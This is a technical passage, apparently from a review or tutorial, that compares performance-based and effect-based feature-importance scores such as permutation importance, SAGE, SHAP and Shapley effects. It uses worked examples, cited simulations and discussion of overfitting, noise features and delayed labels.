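A weaker condition is enough for linear models. Least-squares weights leave residuals that average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. Since the shift in a linear model is b times the change in the feature, the gap from shuffling is zero for the best linear model, even if the true relationship is curved.

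The two scores also agree exactly on the training data of an ordinary least-squares fit, averaged over all possible shuffles, but there the agreement can make a noise feature look useful. Suppose a noise feature with variance 1 gets a weight of 0.2 by chance. Its movement is 2·0.2² = 0.08, and its rise in loss on the training data is also 0.08. On new cases, the expected rise is zero if the features are independent. Scores computed on training data may therefore agree because the model has fitted chance patterns.

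### Models that are nearly right

Real models are never exactly the conditional mean, so it helps to know how fast the gap shrinks as they get closer. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, note that for squared error the excess risk of a model is exactly its mean squared distance from the conditional mean. If the features are independent, the formula for the gap then implies that

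|rise − movement| ≤ √(2 · excess risk · movement)

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the average square of f − f̄ is half the movement. With an excess risk of 0.01 and a movement of 4, the two scores can differ by at most 0.28, or 7% of the movement. With the same excess risk and a movement of 0.02, they can differ by up to 0.02, so the rise could be zero. A feature whose movement is more than twice the excess risk must have a positive rise. In the worked example the excess risk is 7.25, so this guarantee applies only to movements above 14.5, and none of the features moves that much.

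Analysts do not know the excess risk, but it cannot exceed the model's expected squared error on new cases, which they can estimate from test data. The resulting check is conservative and is of little use for minor features or for models of very noisy outcomes.

Zhao and Williamson instead compare the refitting score for a pair of fitted models with its value for the best possible pair. As given earlier, the difference is the excess risk of the model without j minus that of the full model, and this formula is exact for squared error. If both models' distances from their conditional means shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, the squared distances shrink faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). The fitted and population scores then have the same large-sample behaviour. In Zhao and Williamson's simulations, the methods for estimating the two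 scores agreed most closely when the learning algorithm suited the process that generated the data.

The gap between lost performance and movement closes more slowly, because it is proportional to the distance itself instead of its square. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the fitted weight is 1.1:

- The movement is 2.42 instead of 2, an error of 21%.
- The rise from shuffling is 2.2 instead of 2, an error of 10%.
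- The refitting score is 0.99 instead of 1, an error of 1%, if the model without the feature is the best possible.

So a model can be good enough to estimate what a feature contributes to the best predictions even when its two shuffling scores visibly differ.

### Averaging instead of shuffling

In the worked example, SAGE gave the three features scores of 0, 5 and −2.25, and shuffling gave them 4, 6 and 0. They differ because shuffling computes the loss of a prediction made with a single replacement value, while SAGE averages the predictions before computing the loss.

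Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, an effect-based method for single cases, split the squared movement of a case into two parts:

expected squared movement = variance of f′ + (f − f̄)²

They call the variance of the new predictions "dispersion" and the squared distance between the original prediction and their average "displacement". For example, when x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the original prediction is 3. Replacing x1 gives predictions of 2·x1′ + 1, which have an average of 1 and a variance of 4. The dispersion is therefore 4 and the displacement is (3 − 1)² = 4, for a total of 8. If x1 is 0 instead, the dispersion is still 4 but the displacement is 0. When the replacement values have the right distribution, dispersion and displacement have the same average over the whole population, which is 4 in this example.

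Averaging the predictions first removes the dispersion and keeps the displacement. This halves the movement, from 2b² to b². It also lowers the rise in loss by the same b², because a randomly varying prediction has the squared error of its average plus its own variance. The gap stays the same:

| Feature | Rise, shuffling | Movement, shuffling | Rise, averaging (SAGE) | Movement, averaging (Shapley effect) | Gap either way |
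|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| x2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| x3 | 0 | 4.5 | −2.25 | 2.25 | −4.5 |

SAGE also averages over the orders in which features can be added, but this doesn't change the score here. The features are independent and the model has no interactions, so removing a feature has the same effect whichever others are missing.

Averaging over a finite number of replacement values lands in between. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that averaging n predictions before computing the squared error gives

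(1 + 1/n) · (total Sobol index, in units of variance)

if the model approaches the conditional mean and the replacement values are plausible given the other features. A single replacement gives double the index and ten give 10% too much, and multiplying by n/(n + 1) corrects this. They note that an earlier theorem by Hooker and colleagues had treated refitting and conditional replacement as equal, overlooking the factor of two. After halving, the two do match. *Disentangled Feature Importance* shows that both then equal the variance left in the conditional mean, on average, once all the other features are known.

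Halving the shuffling scores makes them match the averaging scores only if the model is good. In the worked example, halving gives 2, 3 and 0, still far from the averaging scores of 0, 5 and −2.25. For a flawed model, the two methods can rank features differently, because the averaging score equals the shuffling score minus an amount that depends on how heavily the model uses the feature. Suppose β = 1 for two features and the model gives them weights of 1 and 2. Shuffling scores them 2 and 4, but averaging scores them 1 and 0.

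### Putting the model's output in place of the label

SAGE and Shapley effects are closer relatives than their values for the worked example suggest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classify the 26 methods in their scheme not only by how they remove features and what they measure but also by how they summarise the results. Some of the scores discussed so far fit in as follows:

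| Score | How to remove | What to measure | How to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal replacement | Loss against the labels | Remove one feature |
| Refitting | New model | Loss against the labels | Remove one feature |
| SAGE | Conditional replacement (marginal in practice) | Loss against the labels | Shapley value |
| Shapley effects | Conditional replacement | Loss against the full model's output | Shapley value |

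In theory, SAGE and Shapley effects differ only in what they measure. Covert and colleagues show in a supplement to the SAGE paper that Shapley effects are SAGE with squared error as the loss and the model's own output as the label.

Of the 26 methods, seven measure the loss over a dataset against the labels, and only Shapley effects measure it against the model's output. But the three choices are independent, so an analyst can make an effect-based version of any of the seven by replacing the labels with the model's output, as we did to turn permutation importance into the mean squared movement.

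The supplement also shows when the substitution makes no difference. Let f be the conditional mean and S a set of features. The best prediction of the label from S is then the same as the best prediction of f from S, and the reduction in squared error from knowing S is

Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X_S)] = Var(E[Y | X_S]) = Var(E[f | X_S])

SAGE divides the expression on the left among the features, and Shapley effects divide the one on the right. The two expressions are equal for every set of features, so the Shapley values are equal too. With the true weights in the worked example, both methods give 1, 9 and 0. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) uses the same identity to read loss-based scores for an optimal model as shares of the label's explained variance.

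The two sets of scores can also coincide in other cases, although Covert and colleagues call this the only one. If the model in the worked example were f = x1, leaving out x2, it would not be the conditional mean, yet both methods would give scores of 1, 0 and 0. The model uses x1 correctly, and when the features are independent, both methods give a score of 0 to any feature the model ignores.

Fumagalli and colleagues define two cooperative games, each of which assigns a value to every set of features. In the sensitivity game, the value is the variance of the prediction. In the risk game, it is the negative expected loss. In either game, an analyst can measure a feature's importance by adding it to the empty set, removing it from the full set, or computing its Shapley value. In the sensitivity game with independent features, these three measures are the first-order Sobol index, the total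 Sobol index and the Shapley effect, apart from scaling. In the risk game, the Shapley value is SAGE.

If f is the conditional mean and the missing features are replaced with plausible values, the values in the two games differ only by a constant, the variance of the label. Comparing two sets cancels this constant, so each of the three options gives the same score in both games.

Fumagalli and colleagues treat permutation importance as the result of removing one feature from the full set in the risk game. The match is loose, because their game averages the predictions before computing the loss. In the worked example, removing x1 in the risk game gives 0, whereas shuffling it gives 4. In another supplement to the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues note this difference for conditional permutation tests, which average outside the loss instead of inside it.

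### Log loss and other losses

A classifier that predicts a probability p usually has log loss instead of squared error. If shuffling changes p to p′, the loss of a case with label Y, which is 1 or 0, rises by

Y·ln(p/p′) + (1 − Y)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))

*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) uses this expression in its algorithm for conditional replacement. Putting p in place of Y gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p′, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average extra log loss from predicting p′ when the true probability is p, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Here it takes the place of the squared movement:

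rise in log loss = E[divergence from p to p′] + E[(Y − p)·(log-odds of p − log-odds of p′)]

The gap is again the average product of a residual and a shift, but the shift is now on the log-odds scale. The gap is zero if p is the true probability given the features.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.8 probability of disease, and shuffling a feature changes it to 0.5. The effect-based score, which is the divergence between the two predictions, is 0.193 regardless of how many patients have the disease. If 80% of the group have it, the log loss also rises by 0.193. If 90% have it, the original prediction was too low, and the loss rises by 0.331. If only 60% have it, the loss falls by 0.085, because 0.5 is a better prediction for this group than 0.8.

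The result for SAGE also holds here. Covert and colleagues prove that when the classifier predicts the true probabilities, the reduction in log loss from a set of features equals the mutual information between those features and the label. For the two coins whose mismatch determines the label, the total is ln 2 (about 0.69), and each coin gets half. Replacing the labels with the model's own probabilities gives the same scores.

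But Wang and colleagues warn that the factor of two between shuffling and averaging can fail outside squared error. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, with both values equally common, correctly moves the predicted probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Shuffling raises the log loss by 0.88 and averaging raises it by 0.37, a ratio of 2.4. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, the ratio is 3.5. Under log loss, shuffling therefore gives extra weight to features that move predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, even when those probabilities are correct.

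Squared error and log loss belong to a larger family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function φ, and the loss D(Y, f) is the height of φ at Y above the line that touches φ at f. For the whole family,

rise in loss = E[D(f, f′)] + E[(Y − f)·(φ′(f) − φ′(f′))]

where φ′(f) is the slope of φ at f. The scores therefore agree for the conditional mean under any loss in this family. The effect-based score has to treat the original prediction as the truth, though, because the order matters for most of these losses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.8 to 0.5 is 0.193, but from 0.5 to 0.8 it is 0.223.

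Absolute error is outside the family, and the scores can disagree even for the best possible model. If the labels of some cases are −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0, with an average absolute error of 0.67. If shuffling moves the prediction to 0.5, the average error rises to 0.83. The prediction moves by 0.5, but the average error rises by only 0.17 because the prediction is now closer to the labels equal to 1.

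## Should a feature count if the model uses it without benefit?

Performance-based and effect-based scores agree for the best possible model and disagree most when a model uses a noise feature. In the worked example, shuffling the noise feature x3 changes the predictions by a mean square of 4.5 but leaves the expected error unchanged, so the effect-based score is 4.5 and the performance-based score is zero. Some researchers consider the 4.5 misleading because x3 doesn't improve the predictions, while others consider it correct because the model does use x3, which a score of zero doesn't show.

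### How a model comes to rely on noise

Training lowers the loss on a finite set of cases, and chance patterns lower that loss just as real ones do. Suppose the labels are noise with variance 1, and an analyst fits a linear regression to 200 cases with 50 normally distributed noise features. Each feature is slightly correlated with the labels by chance, so least squares gives it a small weight, typically about 0.08 above or below zero. Together the 50 features explain about a quarter of the variance of the training labels. The expected squared error is about 0.75 on the training cases but 1.34 on new ones, which is worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero.

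Decision trees pick up noise differently, through their choice of splits. At each step, the algorithm chooses the feature and cut-off that best separate the labels. With 120 cases, a continuous feature has up to 119 possible cut-offs and a yes-or-no feature has one, so the continuous feature is more likely to fit the labels by chance. Near the bottom of a deep tree, only a few cases remain in each group, so many of the splits are due to chance.

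### Training data and test data

Christoph Molnar gives an extreme demonstration in *Feature Importance*, a chapter from an early edition of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. He trained a support vector machine on 200 cases with 50 random features and a random outcome. This is a flexible model that predicts from a case's similarity to training cases. He compares the task to predicting tomorrow's temperature from lottery numbers. The model's mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, where always predicting zero would have given 0.78.

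Molnar then computed permutation importance as a ratio. Many features appeared important on the training data, and a feature called X42 had the highest score, 1.21. On new data X42 scored 1.04, but the extra 0.04 is chance. The expected ratio on new data is exactly 1, because shuffling replaces noise with noise. Yet the partial dependence curve for X42 showed that the model's predictions clearly changed with the feature's value.

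Molnar made a case for both test data and training data. Errors measured on training data are too low, so importance scores computed from them are unreliable. On the other hand, X42's score of 1.21 shows that the model has learned to use it. Analysts also often want to train the final model on every case they have, which leaves no test data, and cross-validation would score models that differ from the final one. Molnar left the choice to the reader. A later edition of the chapter recommends unseen data for permutation importance, and SHAP or partial dependence for finding out which features the model used.

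The later advice is better. A badly overfitted model has nearly memorised its training labels, so its residuals on those cases are close to zero and permutation importance nearly equals an effect-based score. Permutation importance on training data measures reliance only for that reason. An analyst who wants to measure reliance can directly compute how much the predictions move when the feature is permuted, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

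Overfitting also inflates the training scores of useful features. In *PFI*, a student chapter from LMU Munich, Dankers simulated a yes-or-no label that depends on four independent features. Dankers then trained gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With a well-tuned model, the importance ratios ran from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. When Dankers deliberately overfitted the model, the test ratios hardly changed, but the training ratios spread much further. The order of the features stayed the same in every case.

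Part of that spread probably comes from using a ratio. If overfitting lowers the training loss from 0.10 to 0.05 and the loss after shuffling stays at 0.40, their ratio doubles from 4 to 8, but their difference only grows from 0.30 to 0.35.

Comparing a feature's importance on the training and test sets is more informative than choosing one. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example in scikit-learn's documentation, adds one random numerical and one random categorical column to a dataset and trains a random forest. The numerical column ranks significantly higher by permutation importance on the training set than on the test set. The example presents this difference as confirmation that the forest is flexible enough to overfit using that column, and suggests repeating the analysis with at least ten cases in each leaf of a tree.

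The forest's built-in score, mean decrease in impurity, adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit to the training data. It gives both random columns a positive importance, which scikit-learn attributes to the use of training data. The ELI5 manual page *Permutation Importance* says that users with no separate test data can use training data to inspect a model, but not to learn which features matter for new cases.

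For effect-based scores, the choice of cases usually matters less. According to Molnar, a partial dependence plot can use training data or new data. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), however, computes SHAP on separate cases because training cases would inflate the scores of memorised features. Both positions are reasonable. A partial dependence curve averages over many artificial combinations of values, few of which closely match a training case. SHAP divides up the predictions for actual cases, and those predictions can be unusually extreme if the model has memorised the cases. If a deep tree has isolated one training case with a label of 10 and the average prediction is 5, SHAP has to divide the extra 5 among the features, even if the label was a fluke. An auditor who cares about future applicants should therefore compute SHAP on new cases too.

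### SHAP and noise features in random forests

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, measured how much importance SHAP assigns to noise features. He fitted random forests to 100 simulated datasets, each with 120 cases, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the label, SHAP gave higher scores to features with more distinct values. In a second simulation, only the two-category feature was related to the label, with a 0.35 probability of a positive label in one category and 0.65 in the other. The inflated scores of the noise features distorted the ranking. Mean decrease in impurity had the same bias, but more severely.

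His correction relies on the fact that two forests trained on different cases learn the same real patterns but different coincidences:

1. Split the data into two parts, A and B, and train a forest on each.
2. Compute SHAP values for the cases in B twice, once with the forest trained on B and once with the forest trained on A.
3. For each feature, fit a line through the origin that predicts the values from forest A using the values from forest B.
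4. Multiply the feature's values from forest B by the slope of its line.

For a noise feature, the two sets of values are nearly unrelated, so the slope is close to zero and the score shrinks. In a simulation with 240 cases and a stronger signal, one forest's values for the relevant feature explained 91% of the variance in the other's, compared with at most 5% for each noise feature. A version that takes less computation uses only one forest and compares each tree's SHAP values on its own training cases with those on the cases left out of its sample.

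Loecher then tested how well different scores separate relevant features from noise. He simulated 2,000 cases with 50 features, five of which affected the label, and repeated this 100 times. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature:

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean decrease in impurity | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
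| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.66 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, left-out cases only | 0.73 |
| Mean absolute SHAP after the correction | 0.89 |

The built-in score did far worse than guessing because the relevant features had few distinct values and most of the noise features had many. Permutation importance reached only 0.65, even though a noise feature has an expected score of zero. Its estimates vary around zero, and the signal in this simulation was weak. No relevant feature could change the probability of a positive label by more than ten percentage points, so chance variation could easily hide its importance and worsen the ranking.

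Loecher's example with real data is a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex, ticket class and an arbitrary passenger number. For passenger 42, the passenger number made the second-largest contribution to the prediction and ticket class made the smallest. After the correction, the passenger number contributed almost nothing.

The corrected explanation is more believable as an account of the shipwreck, but it describes the forest less accurately. Loecher rescales the corrected values so that they still add up to the prediction. Suppose sex and passenger number each add 0.10 to someone's predicted probability of survival, and their slopes are 0.9 and 0. The correction gives 0.09 and 0, and rescaling gives 0.20 and 0. Sex now gets credit for the 0.10 that passenger number added. Loecher acknowledges that this is a bias only for someone who wants to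 learn about relationships in the data, and that for someone studying the forest it "actually represents a true effect".

He also suggests using the correlation between the two sets of SHAP values to check each feature for overfitting. Including a few noise features often reduces accuracy only slightly, he argues, but it can make explanations extremely misleading. Neural networks, like random forests, can have this problem. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), the SHAP rankings from networks trained on biological data changed more as the number of noise features increased. The size of the change also depended on how large the networks' layers were, and some of the networks became less accurate.

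### Prediction contribution and error contribution

Samuele Mazzanti, a data scientist, makes the same distinction for practitioners in KDnuggets' *Your Features Are Important?* (2023). His warning example is a customer ID left in a model by accident. The model may rely on the ID heavily although it makes predictions for new customers worse. He proposes two scores, both computed from SHAP values:

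prediction contribution of j = average of |SHAP value of j|

error contribution of j = average of (|error| − |error without j|)

Prediction contribution is another name for mean absolute SHAP value. Error contribution compares the model's error with and without feature j, where the prediction without j is the full prediction minus j's SHAP value. This measure is performance-based, but its sign is reversed, so a negative value means the feature helps.

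Suppose a model predicts an income of $53,000, and age contributes +$3,000 to that prediction. If the person earns $50,000, the prediction would have been correct without age, so age has an error contribution of +$3,000. If the person earns $56,000, age reduces the error from $6,000 to $3,000, so its error contribution is −$3,000. Age's prediction contribution is +$3,000 in both cases.

With squared instead of absolute errors, the error contributions in the worked example are the SAGE scores with their signs reversed. The error contribution of x3 is then 2.25, while its permutation importance is 0. Error contribution can therefore show that a feature is harmful when permutation importance shows only that it is useless.

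Mazzanti computed both scores for boosted trees trained to predict the return on gold 22 days ahead from 120 features, which were past returns on various assets. On the training data, the features that moved the predictions most also reduced the errors most. On the validation data, some influential features made the predictions worse. For example, the previous day's return on a US bond fund moved the predicted return by 0.092 percentage points on average and increased the average error by 0.013 points.

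He then removed features one at a time, retraining the model at each step. One procedure always removed the feature with the smallest prediction contribution, and the other removed the one with the highest error contribution. He chose the best model from each procedure on the validation data:

| Feature removed at each step | Features in the best model | Mean absolute error on test data |
|---|---|---|
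| Smallest prediction contribution | 19 | 2.04 |
| Highest error contribution | 17 | 1.94 |

The 5% improvement is modest evidence because it comes from one dataset and one split. Mazzanti also assigned days to the training, validation and test sets at random. Neighbouring days probably have similar 22-day returns, so many test days had near-copies in the training data. The results might not hold for days later than those in the training data. The aim was also to reduce prediction error, which favours a score that measures prediction error.

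*Anatomy of out of sample forecasting accuracy* (2022) develops the idea more formally for models that economists refit as new data arrive. One of its Shapley-based scores splits the loss on later data exactly among the predictors, and another measures how much each predictor contributes to the predictions on the training data. A "model accordance score" compares how the two scores rank the predictors. A low value indicates that the predictors the models rely on are not the ones that make the forecasts accurate.

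### What each score gets right

A biologist who wants to know which genes are linked to a disease has good reason to prefer a score of zero for a noise gene. If a forest has memorised chance patterns in that gene, the gene greatly changes the forest's predictions, but it would be a mistake to publish this as a finding about the disease. Molnar, Dandl and colleagues (2020) list overfitting and underfitting among the reasons why importance scores mislead people who want to learn about the underlying data. A performance-based score on test data guards against crediting noise, although it can still miss a useful gene that the model ignores.

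An auditor has equally good reason to prefer the effect-based measure. In the earlier bank example, shuffling a noise feature reversed about 26% of the decisions without changing the expected error, so it would be false to report that the feature does not matter.

So a noise feature should count as important to the model and as unimportant to the outcome. Neither answer corrects the other.

Using both scores, with the loss measured on both training and test data, helps to diagnose what has gone wrong:

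| Movement of predictions | Rise in training loss | Rise in test loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The model uses the feature, and the pattern holds for new cases |
| Large | Large | Near zero | The model has fitted chance patterns in the feature |
| Large | Near zero | Near zero | The metric misses the change, as accuracy does when only confidence changes |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | The model ignores the feature, although a better model might use it |

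For a linear model with independent features, the ratio of the rise in test loss to the movement in predictions shows whether the model gives a feature too much or too little weight. Mazzanti reasons similarly about gold's own earlier return. Because this feature reduced the errors by more than its prediction contribution suggested, he concludes that the model may be underusing it.

A small test set can make this diagnosis unreliable, because the labels add noise to the performance-based score. Suppose a model gives a feature its correct weight of 0.1, and the label noise has variance 1. The expected rise in error and the expected movement in predictions are both 0.02. With 1,000 test cases and one shuffle, the standard error is about 0.009 for the rise and about 0.001 for the movement. An analyst could therefore see a rise near zero and wrongly conclude that the model had overfitted. Repeating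 the shuffle removes only part of this error, so the analyst also needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of test cases.

Some applied researchers already report both kinds of score. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses models to predict the results of cooperation experiments. It reports permutation importance, averaged over 30 shuffles, to measure how much each feature contributes to performance on unseen data, and SHAP to show the size and direction of each feature's effect on the predictions.

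### Tests with known answers

Several groups have compared scores on synthetic data, where they know which features matter to the outcome because they wrote the formula that generates the labels. But a model trained on the data may work differently from the formula. In the worked example, permutation importance ranks the features by their true weights, and the movement ranks them by the model's own weights. Which score does better therefore depends on which weights the researchers treat as correct.

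**Feature selection.** Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, took their answer from the data. In their first experiment, three features determined whether a label's average was 1, 2, 3 or 4, and three others were noise. They put the true importance of the main feature at 80% and that of the two minor ones at 10% each. They compared the built-in scores of several tree-based models with SHAP applied to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. With 5,000 cases, the average shares were:

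| Features | True share | Optimal Trees, built-in score | XGBoost, built-in score | XGBoost, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main feature | 80% | 79% | 92% | 53% |
| Two minor features together | 20% | 21% | 5% | 28% |
| Three noise features together | 0% | 0.03% | 3% | 20% |
| Three noise features, noisier labels | 0% | 0.05% | 10% | 32% |

Optimal Trees chooses all the splits of a single tree together. CART, the standard method, chooses them one at a time and did almost as well here.

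Part of SHAP's apparent error comes from how the true shares are defined. They correspond roughly to variance, while mean absolute SHAP averages distances, so it would give the main feature only about 68% even for a model that matched the formula exactly. In the experiment, SHAP gave the main feature 65% of the credit that went to the three relevant features, close to that 68%, so the real discrepancy is the 20% that went to noise.

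In two further experiments, random decision trees generated the labels using three of seven features. SHAP again gave more credit to the unused features than Optimal Trees did, including when some features had only a few distinct values. Yet Optimal Trees and XGBoost were almost equally accurate on test data, at 99.84% and 99.81% in the second experiment with 5,000 cases.

Dunn and colleagues conclude that SHAP on XGBoost is a poor tool for selecting features, and their results support this. The results do not show that SHAP described XGBoost inaccurately, because the researchers did not check how much the noise features changed its predictions. They also did not test permutation importance. The single trees may have scored well because they used the noise features less, regardless of the importance score applied. All three researchers work at the company Interpretable AI, and Dunn co-developed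 Optimal Trees.

*Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (Alonso and Carbó, 2022), a Bank of Spain working paper, compared SHAP with permutation importance on generated datasets that resemble loan applications. Alonso and Carbó controlled how strongly each feature affected default, and varied the number of features, the number of applicants and the share of defaults. They then trained XGBoost and neural networks and measured how closely each score's ranking of the features matched the true one. SHAP was more accurate overall, particularly for XGBoost, but the results varied considerably with the dataset and the model.

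SHAP, the effect-based score, did better even though the known answer again concerned the data, possibly because Alonso and Carbó carefully tuned their models to perform well on test data. Permutation importance has an advantage only when a model uses some features wrongly. When a model is nearly right, both scores should rank the features in almost the same order, and the score with less random error is more likely to recover that order. SHAP does not use the labels, so label noise doesn't add to its random error once the model is trained. If this explanation is right, the result does not carry over to overfitted models.

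*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. It found that 42% of the papers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model, and another 15% used ambiguous language.

To test such conclusions, they simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a linear approval rule. A neural network predicted the approvals with 86% accuracy and an AUC of 0.93. For 100 applicants, they compared each explanation with the true marginal effects, which measure how much a change in each feature affects approval. SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the direction or order of the effects. They then generated 100 simpler datasets with 3 to 100 independent features and no noise in the labels. With more than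 20 features, SHAP generally got the direction right less than half the time.

Much of the failure in these results follows from the definition of SHAP. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to the average, so its sign is the opposite of the weight's for applicants who are below average on that feature. Even with a perfect model, the two signs would match only about half the time. For example, one simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, and SHAP identified this as the largest push towards approval. The test counts this sensible explanation as an error because more late payments make approval less likely.

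Ragodos and colleagues recognise this problem and divide each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average. This raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. More accurate networks raised it further, but it was still imperfect at an AUC of 0.99. Because the test compared explanations with true effects in the data, the remaining errors better indicate the risk of drawing conclusions about the world from a model. The test covered explanations of single predictions, not permutation importance or the global average of absolute SHAP values. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about data and testing those hypotheses by other means.

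**Simulations at the Bank of England.** In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino report a larger simulation that includes both kinds of score. They generated datasets with 50,000 cases and 50 features, where the label was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each. They compared the resulting rankings of the top ten features with the ranking by true weights, and repeated everything 500 times.

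With independent features, all four methods recovered the true ranking almost perfectly, as the theory predicts for models trained on so many cases. This half of the simulation therefore could not show which kind of method is better. With correlated features (median absolute correlation about 0.20), the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement.

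Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods can give users a false sense of how a model works. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because they judged the methods against the weights that generated the data. A model trained on correlated features may weight those features differently, and an accurate description of that model would then get a low mark. To test whether a score describes a model correctly, researchers need to know the model's own weights. They could build a model by hand that gives some weight to noise features, then check whether each score reflects that weight.

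## Which scores need true labels

Training a predictive model requires labels. Once the model is trained, performance-based scores still need a label for every case they use, while effect-based scores need only the feature values.

The table below lists what the usual version of each score requires. "Held-out data" means test data, and "curve-variance scores" are scores based on partial dependence or ALE curves.

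| Score | Labels when computing the score? | Held-out data? | Refitted models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refitting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAGE | Yes | Yes | No |
| SHAP applied to the loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean absolute SHAP | No | Advisable if the model overfits | No |
| Sobol indices | No | No | No |
| Shapley effects | No | No | No |
| Curve-variance scores | No | No | No |
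| Impurity importance in trees | Only the training labels, through the splits | No, except in a corrected version | No |

The scores that use labels need held-out data because a model's loss on its own training cases is usually too low.

A score may need labels only for refitting the model. Covert and colleagues include in their scheme an early Shapley-based method called IME. Its 2009 version trains a separate model for every set of features and records how the prediction changes. This comparison uses no labels, so the score is effect-based, but training the extra models still requires labelled data.

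### SHAP applied to the loss

Ordinary SHAP divides one prediction among the features. SHAP applied to the loss divides the improvement in that prediction's loss, so it needs the case's true label. SAGE is the average of these loss-based scores over all cases, although Covert and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid explaining each case separately.

Take the case x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 from the worked example, where the model predicts 3 and its average prediction is 0. If the label is 4, knowing x1 first cuts the squared error from 16 to 4, and knowing it after x2 cuts the error from 9 to 1. The credit for x1 is the average of 12 and 8, which is 10. If noise had made the label 0, the same features would have made the prediction worse:

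| What SHAP divides | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction, whatever the label | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The fall in squared error, if the label is 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| The fall in squared error, if the label is 0 | −6 | −3 | 0 | −9 |

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses this kind of score to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The researchers had four years of records covering 147,000 procedures. They trained the model on the first year and used the other three to simulate deployment.

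In one test, the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped two-thirds of the way through the data. The model's overall loss did not reveal the error, but the part of the loss due to the room 6 feature changed clearly when the swap began. An effect-based score could have missed the error, because swapping two equally busy rooms hardly changes how much the room affects predictions on average.

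The method also found two previously unknown problems. A temporary fault in the hospital's record system caused a spike in the loss attributed to the general anaesthesia feature. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first but gradually became less useful and eventually made predictions worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for this disorder took.

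Hospital staff know how long a procedure took as soon as the patient leaves the room, so this model's labels arrive almost immediately. Labels for many other models take much longer to arrive.

### Impurity importance

Mean decrease in impurity, the built-in score of many tree-based models, is an in-between case. An analyst can read it from a finished tree without supplying any labels, but the training labels determined every number in it. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, write the contribution of one split as

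w·H(node) − w_left·H(left branch) − w_right·H(right branch)

where each w is the share of the training cases that reach that point. H is the impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are there. For numerical labels it is their variance. A feature's score is the sum over all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees in a forest.

With numerical labels, each split's contribution measures both how much the split improves performance and how far it moves the predictions. Suppose four training cases with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0 reach a node, where the tree would predict their average, 0.5. A split that separates the ones from the zeros lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0. It also moves each prediction by 0.5, so the mean squared movement is 0.25 too. The two amounts are equal at every split because each branch predicts the average of its own training labels. In this example, both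 would still be 0.25 if the feature were a random number that happened to line up with the labels.

Noise features can therefore get positive scores, as the random columns did in scikit-learn's example. Zhou and Hooker simulated data with one relevant two-category feature and four noise features. The relevant feature ranked first only when its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.2 in classification, or when its weight exceeded about 0.6 in regression with noise of variance 1.

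Their correction also uses the splits' improvement on cases outside the tree's training sample. They prove that a feature with no predictive power then has an expected score of zero. The corrected score therefore needs held-out labels, like the other performance-based scores. The usual version uses no new data, so it stays the same while the model is in use, even if the features or outcomes change.

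### Delayed and selective labels

A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how delayed labels affect the monitoring of a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day. An alarm goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm goes off soon after the model begins to deteriorate. A one-week delay postpones the alarm by several simulation steps, each about 1.7 days long. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm does not go off before the simulation ends.

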